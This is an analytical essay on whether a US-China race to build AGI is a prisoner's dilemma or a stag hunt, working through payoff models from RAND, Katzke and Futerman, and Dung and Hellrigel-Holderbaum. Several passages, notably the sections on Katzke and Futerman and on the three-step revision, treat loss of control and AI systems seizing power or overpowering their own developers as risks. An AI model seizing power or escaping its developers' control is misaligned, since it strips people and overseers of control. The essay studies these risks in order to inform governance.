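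Delays can be much shorter under other assumptions. If each state loses 5 a year instead of 1 while there is no agreement, the expected wait at the 10% rate falls to about nine months. Fearon also concedes that his assumption of only two possible deals is restrictive. If states can offer any compromise and know each other's preferences, they usually agree immediately in standard bargaining models. If they are unsure of each other's preferences, delay may return, because a state can hold out to show that it can tolerate the delay.

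In the model, a state's power is its ability to do without an agreement. A state that loses less without cooperation holds out longer and is more likely to get the terms it wants, and it is also less willing to abide by a deal that disadvantages it. With more than two states, one that holds out too long also risks being left behind. France and Germany used this threat against Britain in the 1980s, when they raised the prospect of their own free trade area during the negotiations over the Single European Act. The threat works only against a state that the others can do without, which would hardly describe the United States or China in an agreement on frontier AI.

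### Which problem stops agreements?

Fearon cites several studies in which negotiators worried much more about the terms of a deal than about cheating. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, negotiators made the decisive concessions only when the US government's authority to negotiate was about to expire. Two rounds later, in the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

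Fearon explains why this evidence is less decisive than it looks. States that expect any deal to collapse have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms. They may instead issue vague declarations, discuss how to improve monitoring or not negotiate at all. A researcher who studies only serious negotiations will therefore miss many of the cases in which fear of cheating prevented an agreement. Similarly, governments may discuss AI restraint only in generalities because they disagree about the terms of a treaty, or because they see no point in arguing over one that nobody could enforce.

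Cheating can also ruin cooperation after states reach a deal. Drezner, who studied economic sanctions by groups of states, found that cooperation helps the leading state when an international organisation supports the effort. Without that support, the leading state does significantly worse than if it had acted alone. In his account, the same organisation can enforce the agreement, reassure governments and help them resist pressure at home.

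### The early Cold War

To separate the two problems, Fearon looked at arms control through the 1950s and 1960s instead of at particular treaties. Monitoring was difficult at first. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested that inspectors would be unable to resist spying. American governments said that any agreement would be unenforceable without inspections. Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests stalled over inspections for six years, and in 1963 the two sides agreed on a limited ban whose breaches each could detect from outside the other's territory. Satellites later made it possible to count missiles without entering the other country. In the SALT talks that followed, the main obstacles were disagreements over which missiles to count and what levels to allow each side.

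Yet Fearon thinks that monitoring was not the main obstacle, even in the 1950s. He cites a June 1955 memorandum in which the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production indefinitely, which gave the United States a bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles supported a proposal for mutual aerial inspection because it would divert public pressure for disarmament, not because it would make an agreement possible. Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials were in deadlock, meaning that they preferred an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could conceive of. Fearon instead thinks both sides found the race costly, but one expected to get better terms by waiting.

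The memorandum fits Fearon's reading well, but it does not rule out Evangelista's, because a government that will accept restraint only after its rival has weakened behaves until then like one in deadlock. The 1950s are also an awkward test of the model. If no agreement was enforceable before satellites, then under the model both sides had little reason to bargain seriously, whatever they thought of the terms. The SALT talks are better evidence, because monitoring had become feasible and the two sides still argued for years about the terms.

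### What is left of the distinction

Fearon's argument defeats the practice of giving a whole field, such as arms control or trade, a single label. It is less damaging when the labels describe particular difficulties within a negotiation. Fearon accepts that a few agreements, such as air traffic control guidelines, largely enforce themselves, and that bargaining and enforcement problems arise differently from one issue to another. Scholars also kept using the typology. Aggarwal and Dupont, in *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy*, a textbook chapter, present assurance and suasion alongside the prisoner's dilemma, coordination, chicken and "called bluff". Licht, in *Games Commissions Play*, divides stock market regulation into separate issues. He models corporate disclosure rules mainly as a prisoner's dilemma, but finds harmony and stag hunts in the rules against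 fraud and insider trading.

The terms of an agreement can also affect whether a state is tempted to break it. Fearon rules out the stag hunt by assuming that cheating always pays more, while it lasts, than the largest possible share of the benefits. Suppose instead that cheating yields T = 0.7 and that a treaty gives one state 0.8 of the benefits and the other 0.2. The first state gains more from mutual compliance (R = 0.8) than from cheating, so it will comply if it trusts the other, as in a stag hunt. The second gains more from cheating, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and needs monitoring. If the treaty divides the benefits evenly, both have R = 0.5 and both are tempted to cheat. Two governments may therefore be unable to tell which game they are in until they know roughly what the terms would be.

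## Why is the AI race often modelled as a prisoner's dilemma?

The argument that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma rests on four premises. First, the side that first builds very powerful AI gains a lasting military and economic lead. Second, a side that pauses alone gives up its chance of that lead. Third, if the technology goes badly wrong, everyone suffers, whoever built it. Fourth, outsiders cannot easily see progress in AI, so a side could promise to hold back and carry on in secret. A government that accepts all four premises has reason to race if its rival races, and perhaps also if its rival stops.

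The prospect of a lasting lead raises T, the payoff from racing alone, and the prospect of losing that lead lowers S, the payoff from holding back alone. Shared danger keeps S below P, the payoff when both race, as on Stein's overgrazed pasture, but it also lowers T, since a lone racer endangers itself. So T exceeds R, the payoff when both hold back, only if the lead is worth more than the added danger. Secrecy doesn't change the ranking of the four outcomes, but it lets a side that cheats get T for longer.

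*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), is a collection of essays that supports some of these premises and disputes others. In it, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why AI is hard to monitor. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities that others can observe, but the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety.

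*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of the race. Several teams compete to build the first AI, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds instead of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Suppose there are two teams, capability also ranges from 0 to 1, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In equilibrium, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Each of the two teams has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both were fully safe. Full safety is not an equilibrium because a team that lowers its safety level slightly gains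 more from its better chance of winning than it loses from the added risk of disaster. As in a prisoner's dilemma, individual incentives leave both teams worse off, although no safety level is strictly dominant, since the best one depends on the rival's.

### RAND's model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, is the best-known version of the argument. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In its model, two countries each choose once between restraint and racing, without knowing the other's choice. Restraint here means only a slower, more careful baseline pace, while racing means an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one country will develop AGI, whatever they choose.

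Let W be the value of being first and L the value of being second. If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races, the other is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either races, both pay a cost k for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war. Each country's expected payoffs are:

- R = 0.5W + 0.5L
- T = (1 − x)W + xL − k
- P = 0.5W + 0.5L − k
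- S = xW + (1 − x)L − k

Racing improves a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, whatever its rival does. The value of that improvement is g = (0.5 − x)(W − L). Then T − R = g − k, P − S = g and R − P = k. P is greater than S as long as being first is better than being second, and R is greater than P because racing is dangerous. Only the order of T and R can vary. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if g is larger than k, and a stag hunt if k is larger than g. Abraham and colleagues call the second case a "coordination game", although it is not coordination in Stein's sense.

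Suppose W = 100, L = 20 and x = 0.2, which makes g = 24. If k = 10, then T = 74, R = 60, P = 50 and S = 26, and each country prefers to race whatever the other does. If k = 30, then T = 54, R = 60, P = 30 and S = 6, and each country prefers restraint if the other also shows restraint. So despite their paper's title, Abraham and colleagues find that the race could be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

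They summarise the condition as a comparison between the benefits of being first and the risks of acceleration, but the formula is less favourable to racing than that summary. In the example with k = 30, being first instead of second is worth 80, which far outweighs the danger. The game is still a stag hunt because racing alone adds only 30 percentage points to a country's chance of being first. A milder form of restraint would reduce g further. If a country that kept to the slower pace alone still had a 40% chance of being first, g would be 8, and a danger of 10 would be enough to produce a stag hunt.

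Even a very large k does not guarantee restraint. If its rival races, a country loses k whatever it does, and it can still gain g by racing too. Holding back is the better choice only if the probability that the rival will also hold back is above g/k, which is 80% in the second example. Abraham and colleagues therefore want ways for countries to verify each other's conduct even when neither is tempted to exploit the other.

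They also assume that both governments perceive the same benefits and dangers. If one government puts k at 10 and the other at 30, they are the mixed pair described earlier, in which one government's low estimate of the danger is enough to make both race.

### Repeated choices and beliefs about timelines

Countries can revise their choices as AI develops, so Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds. Repetition can sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, but this game ends when AGI arrives. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability q, in which case the countries collect interim returns, such as profits from ordinary AI progress, and choose again.

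If each country must keep its first choice until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

(1 − q)(g − k) < q × m

where m is the extra interim return per round from mutual restraint, compared with racing alone. With g = 24, k = 10 and a 10% chance of AGI per round, m has to be above about 1.6. With a 50% chance it has to be above 14. A country that races alone would normally expect better products and higher profits, which would make m negative. Restraint would then fail in both cases.

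Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is less likely to arrive in any given round. This is true if the contest for AGI is a prisoner's dilemma and restraint has the higher payoff in the meantime. If the contest is a stag hunt, a longer wait can make cooperation harder. With k = 30 and a 50% chance of AGI in each round, restraint holds as long as the interim gain from racing alone is no more than 6 per round. With a 10% chance, that limit falls to about 0.7. The later leaders expect AGI, the more weight they give to profits on the way relative to the final prize and the final danger.

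The results change if countries can react to each other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both restrain themselves until one races, and then both race for good. If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, this sustains restraint when

k > (1 − q) × g

A side that cheats has a better chance of being first only until the other side responds, but the danger it brings on itself is permanent. With g = 24 and k = 10, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, but restraint can last in the repeated game as long as the chance of AGI in a round is below 42%.

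The length of a round is in effect the detection lag in Fearon's model. Suppose a government thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each month. With a lag of five months, there is a 41% chance that AGI arrives before the response, and restraint holds. With a lag of six months, the chance is 47%, and restraint fails. If the monthly chance is 20%, the longest workable lag in whole months is two. Secrecy, which lengthens the lag, is therefore a greater threat to restraint when timelines are short. An agreement that would hold if AGI were decades away could fail if governments expect it next year.

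The real limit is probably tighter. In the model, a country's chance of being first depends only on the choices in the current round, so a country that cheats loses its head start as soon as its rival joins the race. A real developer would keep the knowledge and systems it had secretly gained. Oye warned about this situation, in which one round greatly alters the payoffs of the next.

### The case against a US pause

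Critics of a moratorium usually make a simpler argument, that China would overtake the United States if the United States stopped. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, wrote in October 2025 that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, quotes the line as a precise statement of the prevailing view. In September 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban on superintelligence, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), another think tank, warned that the ban would give China a strategic advantage and leave the underlying risks in place. The same month, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because the country would lose its competitive edge, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium'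 is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*.

These are good arguments that S is below P for the United States. They do not show that T is above R, so they fit a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described the companies' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma" after more than 1,200 employees had signed a petition for an international effort to control the pace of development. Its reason was that everyone might be safer if all slowed down together, but anyone who slowed alone risked defeat. This places R above P and P above S, but again does not show that T is above R.

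AEI writers disagree about what follows. Hal Brands, who writes on foreign policy, argued in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that a government considering a slowdown must also seriously seek reciprocal restraint from China. One can accept this and still agree with Pethokoukis about a pause by the United States alone.

### Deadlock

Some objections to restraint would apply even if China stopped too. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) describes present systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats" and argues that a ban would halt scientific progress. In its response to the Sanders and Casar proposal, ITIF (2026) listed medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower costs among the possible benefits of more capable AI. Americans would forgo these benefits under a ban even if China adopted one too. An opinion piece in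 the Washington Examiner, *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI*, treats speed as an advantage and argues that the strongest builders will make AI safest over time. Someone who reasons this way may well prefer mutual racing (P) to mutual restraint (R). If they also prefer racing alone to both, their preferences match the game called deadlock.

Fear of war could lead a government to the same ranking. Sarah Kreps, in the first essay of the collection that also includes Vaynman and Volpe, argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI when states are unsure what their rivals can do. A faster and more open race might shorten that period and give everyone clearer expectations. If she is right, mutual restraint could prolong the danger it was meant to reduce. But her argument depends on the race being open, and racing states have strong reasons to hide their progress.

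Rivalry over the international order is another possible source of deadlock. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) traces the technology race to incompatible American and Chinese aims, with AI as a means of gaining power over the outcome. An agreement that froze present capabilities would suit the leader better than the laggard. The Chinese experts quoted by Qi already saw American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China and preserve American dominance. A laggard that expects restraint to keep it behind permanently may prefer to race, even if it thinks racing is dangerous. But incompatible aims do not prove deadlock, since the United States and the Soviet Union also had them and still agreed to limit their weapons.

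In Abraham and colleagues' one-shot model, deadlock would arise if k were slightly negative. They dismiss this as implausible because it would mean that uncontrolled AGI benefits both countries. But k could also be negative if a government thought the danger was small and valued the benefits of getting AGI sooner. The model omits those benefits because it assumes that racing affects which country is first, not when AGI arrives.

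The model also assumes that somebody builds AGI even if both countries restrain themselves, so it suits a pace limit better than a ban. We can extend it to a ban by assuming that a world without AGI is worth 40 to each country and that a country that complies with the ban has no chance of being first (x = 0). The other numbers stay the same.

| Agreement | Danger (k) | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
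| Pace limit | 10 | 74 | 60 | 50 | 26 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Pace limit | 30 | 54 | 60 | 30 | 6 | Stag hunt |
| Ban | 10 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 10 | Deadlock |
| Ban | 30 | 70 | 40 | 30 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Even if the two governments' beliefs about the danger stay the same, a ban is harder for them to cooperate on than a pace limit, because a ban also takes away the benefits of AGI. An official who rejects a ban might therefore accept a slower pace.

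### Do the premises hold?

There are reasons to doubt that the first AGI would bring a lasting lead. The essay *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, raises the question of what a country would have won if its rivals built AGI a year or two later. The country would have to use that time to secure its position or stop the others. James Fearon, whose bargaining model appeared earlier, doubts that AGI would let a country destroy a nuclear rival's weapons in a first strike or block every missile sent in reply. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys or other means of delivery. An economic lead could still be very valuable, but a winner that could not safely attack its rival would gain less than the premise suggests, which lowers W − L and therefore the temptation to race.

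How much a lone pauser loses depends on how long it pauses and how far ahead it was. A leader can stay in front if its pause is shorter than its lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks this is not enough, because making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes a more limited commitment, in which a company stops its work on more capable systems, moves staff to safety and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. The company would lose some ground, but not the whole race, so S could be only a little below P for a pause of that kind.

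The danger may also depend on how many sides are racing. Abraham and colleagues assume that one racer causes as much danger as two, and they mention the alternative as a possible extension. Suppose the harm is 10 with one racer and 40 with two. In the original example for a pace limit, the payoff for racing alone (T) is still 74 and the payoff when both hold back (R) is still 60, but the payoff when both race (P) falls to 20, below the 26 for holding back alone (S). The game is then chicken, because a country whose rival races does better by holding back than by racing too.

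Governments act on what they believe about these matters, as Karl Mueller emphasises in the same collection as Fearon. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas spread among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. In RAND's model, believing that AGI is imminent makes retaliation look too slow, and believing that the winner will dominate for good raises the value of winning. Together, these two beliefs could put a government in a prisoner's dilemma even if both were false. Chinese leaders may not share them. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) objects that the race framing obscures differences between the two countries' goals and strategies, and says China leads in physical AI, such as robots. If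 only one government believes in a decisive prize, their payoffs differ, and a model that treats the players as identical does not describe them accurately.

All four premises look different if the winner cannot control what it builds. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven points out that a missile mainly harms the enemy, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens its developer too. In RAND's model the danger is separate from the prize, so a country that wins the race still receives W, minus k. But if control fails, nobody receives W. Being first is then no better than being second, g falls to zero, and a country that holds back alone gives up nothing. Secrecy is still a problem, but mainly because a rival might not understand the danger. Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from a similar worry in *The Manhattan Trap*, where they call the race a trust dilemma.

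Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends largely on how likely leaders think they are to keep control. In a November 2026 essay that Lifland quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejected a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the technology has great benefits. He added that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Someone who would stop for that reason alone, without waiting for rivals to stop, would be in a harmony game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

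## Why do others argue that it is a stag hunt?

Racing alone could be worse for a country than a world in which nobody races, if the country might lose control of its own AI or provoke a war before finishing it. T would then be below R, and the race would be a stag hunt. A 2018 essay from Yale applied the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, deadlock and the stag hunt to AI development in the United States and China, and predicted a stag hunt if both governments thought the potential harm much greater than the benefit. Its numerical example, however, gives harmony instead of a stag hunt. Each racer adds its own risk of disaster, so a state whose rival races gets about −5 by holding back and −10 by racing too.

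### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that advocates of a race need and ask what else follows from them, without trying to predict how powerful superintelligence will be. The first assumption is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, enough to overpower even a nuclear-armed rival. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. A government that rejected either assumption would have little reason to race.

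AI would give a state a decisive advantage only if it increased military power suddenly. If the increase were gradual, rivals could keep up with projects of their own, or see the danger in time to interfere. AI would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a technology would expose the state building it to three dangers in turn.

The first danger is war. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to stop the project before it succeeds. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited. Or it might steal the system, which would eliminate the lead. A rival that did not grasp the stakes would have no reason to do either, but it would also have no reason to race. Secrecy might protect the project, but the necessary data centres are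 hard to hide. A rival that still expected to win might not attack, but only if the race were so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly resorted to military conflict.

A state that avoids war could still lose control of its AI. An AI able to defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of the state that developed it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage makes loss of control more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. Such an advantage depends on capabilities rising too fast for rivals to catch up. At that pace, safety methods that work on one generation of AI may fail on the next before anyone can replace them.

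Even if a state keeps control of its AI system, the company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as the state would have over foreign armies. A coup would be much easier, and democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people. This undermines the case for the United States racing to protect liberal democracy from China.

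Several dangers together can make racing worse than mutual restraint, even if none would alone. Suppose a state values a world without superintelligence at 60, secure victory at 100, and war, loss of control, a coup or defeat at 0. Suppose also that war, loss of control and a coup each have an independent 20% chance of ruining a state that races. If war is the only danger, the expected payoff from racing while the other state holds back (T) is 80. Adding loss of control lowers T to 64, and adding a coup lowers it to 51, which is below the 60 from mutual restraint (R). If both states race, face the same dangers and are equally likely to win, each can expect about 26 (P). A state that holds back alone gets 0 (S). The order is therefore R > T > P > S, which is a stag hunt.

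### Do the dangers remain when the rival holds back?

A danger lowers T only if it is present when the rival holds back. War is clearly such a danger. A rival that has stopped its own project cannot hope to win the race, so it has more reason to attack if it discovers that the other side is still building.

A state that kept developing AI while others held back would still face some, but not all, of the risk of losing control of it. Some of the risk comes from competition, which draws staff and computing power away from safety, and a state with no competitor could take its time. The risk from a sudden leap in capability would remain. A state that was secretly breaking an agreement might also hurry to finish before anyone noticed.

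The danger to democracy doesn't depend on a rival either, but it may not trouble the people who decide. A leader who expects to control the system could see the concentration of power as a benefit. A one-party state also has less democracy to lose. This danger could lower T for one government and leave it unchanged for the other, which would produce the mixed pair described earlier.

In Katzke and Futerman's payoffs (R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0), a state gets far less from racing while its rival holds back (2) than from holding back together (10). With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will. (Read in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, their table swaps T and S and shows a harmony game, but their text clearly describes a stag hunt.)

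They also describe a state that would race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance of China building it if the United States holds back. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, because a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance. It would hold back if it thought the chance of China building was only 5%.

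In this example the United States gains nothing from winning except safety from China. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek survival rather than dominance, because advocates of a race usually justify it as protection against a rival. In Jervis's terms, such a state has a defensive motive for racing but no offensive one, so the assumption does much to make T lower than R. A government that wanted to dominate would value victory more highly relative to the status quo. In the earlier example, lowering R from 60 to 40 puts it below T (51) and turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

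Their argument also applies only to superintelligence. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, and they do not object to the United States seeking a general technological lead. They recommend a narrow agreement on superintelligence projects, which they expect to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt in three steps

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also begin by granting much of what advocates of a race believe. They represent the advocates' view as a prisoner's dilemma and then revise the payoffs three times.

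| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race increases the risk of catastrophe | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the boundary |
| Cooperation reduces risks and brings benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

They first argue for a lower P, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. AI systems could seize power, or a small group could use them to dominate everyone else. A state could start a war to prevent its rival from getting AGI. Repeated disruptions could lead to a general collapse, or people could gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they lose control of society. Advocates of a race often rely on alignment research, which aims to make AI act as its developers intend, but alignment would directly address only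 the risk that AI systems seize power.

A race also makes alignment research less useful. A test that reveals a dangerous system achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

Next they argue that T is lower, because the first country to build AGI may not gain a decisive advantage. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's systems, but not one that is a step or two behind. Military strength may still depend on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to manufacture. A laggard could catch up by training its own model on the leader's outputs or by stealing the leader's model. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that companies could not keep out a determined state. The laggard could also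 sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

They consider the reply that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, could create a large lead before anyone reacted. But such a rapid change would also make it more likely that no human controlled the result, in which case no country would have the advantage. They call none of these points conclusive, and lower T only from 4 to 3.

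T and R are now equal, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant. This is true only of strict dominance. Racing is still as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a state loses nothing by racing. Waltz's hungry hunters were in the same position, because a hare was as good to them as a share of the stag.

Finally, they raise R from 3 to 5 because governments that cooperated could share safety research, agree on tests, prevent misuse and reduce the risk of war. Babic and Wong (2026) likewise compare global AI competition to a stag hunt because of what countries could gain by cooperating on policy, governance and trade. Their version doesn't depend on a catastrophe, but it gives a state less reason to forgo a decisive weapon it thinks it could build.

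Raising R alone is enough to produce a stag hunt. With R = 5 and the advocates' original values of T = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, each side prefers mutual restraint to racing while the other holds back. With the other two revisions, a state can be less sure that its rival will show restraint and still do better by showing restraint itself. If the numbers are read as amounts, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not intend, the threshold falls from two-thirds to one-third.

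The increase in R is questionable because it measures the value of active cooperation, which is more than mutual restraint. A state that cheated in secret might also keep benefiting from shared safety research while it raced, so T could rise too. On the other hand, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could give the danger of racing more weight. They argue that racing is risky even for the likely winner, but in their matrices this risk lowers only P. If it also lowered T by one point, then together with their doubts about a decisive advantage it would bring T down to 2, below the original R of 3. The game would then be a stag hunt even without any benefits from active cooperation.

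Katzke and Futerman take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Their payoffs favour racing in that case (P = 1 if both race, S = 0 for a state that holds back alone), but they add that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. They recall that when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. For someone who agrees with Compton, restraint could be the better choice even if the rival races, provided that a second racer would make extinction more likely.

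### Building a weapon and using it

Opponents of an AI treaty sometimes argue that nuclear weapons are a misleading precedent because a country can build them without using them, whereas building an uncontrollable AGI would be the same act as using it. The commentator Hunter Ash concluded that deterrence cannot work for AGI unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%, because a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

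The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), by a philosophy teacher, uses the same distinction to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose building nuclear weapons lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that alone has them can take 2 from its rival. Using the weapons is a different choice. A country that strikes first suffers retaliation, but its strike destroys some of the weapons its rival could have used against it.

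| Choice | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build nuclear weapons or not | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Use them or not | −2 | 0 | −4 | −5 | Stag hunt |

If building superintelligence is like firing a weapon, the second row is the better comparison. Retaliation makes a nuclear first strike unattractive, and the risk of losing control could do the same for superintelligence. In the post's model, both countries get 0 if neither builds. A country that builds alone either gains at its rival's expense or loses control, which is a disaster for both. T is the average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, so it falls below 0 if disaster is likely enough or bad enough. If disaster is much worse than victory is good, T can be negative even when the probability of disaster is far below 50%.

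According to the post, making defeat in the race worse also cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because it lowers S without changing how T compares with R. Ash's worry still matters, but only because it affects how much trust each side needs.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay that treats the race as a lasting prisoner's dilemma, points out a weakness in the comparison with a nuclear strike. A government that launches missiles at a nuclear power can expect missiles in return. The threat of its own AI turning on it deters a government less, because experts disagree about whether that would happen and the outcome is uncertain.

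### What if the winner would keep control?

The same essay compares AGI with fishing and climate change, which begin as prisoner's dilemmas but can turn into stag hunts as the damage mounts. An overfished sea yields less to everyone, including those who cheat, and the parties have many years to reward cooperation and punish cheating. By contrast, the temptation to race for AGI does not shrink by itself, because AGI does not run out as developers use it, the race may effectively have only one round, and the dangers are hard to see from outside.

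Yet *Why AGI is not like climate change* makes an exception that is central to the dispute. A government gains from racing alone only if alignment is solved, and racing makes a solution less likely. That does little to deter a government that is confident its engineers can solve it.

Defenders of the stag hunt can reply that some dangers remain even if alignment succeeds, but not all of them would deter a government that trusts its own technology. Such a government is unlikely to fear its own misuse of AI. Competition makes a gradual loss of human control more likely, so that danger lowers P more than T. The main remaining danger is war, and the risk of it depends on how much winning is worth. If AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence, winning would be worth more, but a rival would also have more reason to attack. Fearon suspects that it could not, in which case both the prize and the risk of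 war would be smaller. Whether such a government faces a stag hunt therefore depends on whether it believes a rival would attack a nuclear power's data centres.

### What leaders believe

Governments act on what they believe about the prize and the danger, even if those beliefs are wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that a state may, by racing, convince its rival that racing is necessary, and so create the race it feared.

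Katzke and Futerman assume well-informed governments, but their opponents sometimes do too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments that understood AGI well enough to take its risks seriously would also understand that military and economic dominance was at stake. He thought this would make a treaty very unstable, because each side would be tempted to break out and afraid that the other would. Better information about AI could therefore raise a government's estimates of both the danger and the prize, and it favours restraint only if the estimate of the danger rises more.

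Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what would serve their interests. Grace imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, although each horse may contain treasure or soldiers. The cities' hurry doesn't show that bringing in a horse is wise. Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the supposed need to win as a reason to impose large risks on others and not to try to coordinate with rivals they presume are committed to racing.

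The objection from belief is therefore a good reason to doubt that governments will cooperate, but not a good reason to advise them against it. There is also some evidence that the relevant people take the danger seriously. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis do not consider it zero, and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, has mentioned the risk of losing control. These statements show concern, but not how the speakers would weigh the danger against winning alone. Four of the five also run companies and do not make decisions for a state.

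### Relative position

A state may also care whether it does better than its rival, not only how well it does itself. In *Why Nations Cooperate*, Stein argued that this is normal in an arms race. In early 1961, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had 600 to 800 intercontinental missiles, the CIA put the number at 450, and the Navy at 200. The United States had the same number of missiles in every case, but whether it was ahead depended on which estimate was right.

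A state engaged in what Stein calls "difference maximisation" tries to make its own payoff exceed its rival's by as much as possible. If both states do this in the standard stag hunt, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, mutual restraint is worth 4 − 4 = 0 to each and mutual racing is worth 2 − 2 = 0. A state that races alone gets 3 − 1 = 2, and one that holds back alone gets 1 − 3 = −2. Racing is now better whatever the rival does. The two sides also have no reason to negotiate, because neither prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing.

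Few states are likely to care only about the difference between their own payoff and a rival's. Stein also allowed for states that give a rival's payoff more or less weight than their own. The table shows how the same stag hunt changes if both states subtract none, half or all of the other's payoff from their own.

| Share of rival's payoff subtracted | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
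| None | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| Half | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| All | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | Racing is dominant and restraint has no shared benefit |

This game remains a stag hunt as long as the share is below one-third. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs (R = 10, T = 2, P = 1, S = 0), it remains one up to four-fifths, because mutual restraint is so much better than racing alone. Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) similarly concludes that concern for relative gains matters much less if the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma. It also matters less with more than two competitors, but this is of little help if the AI race is mainly between two states.

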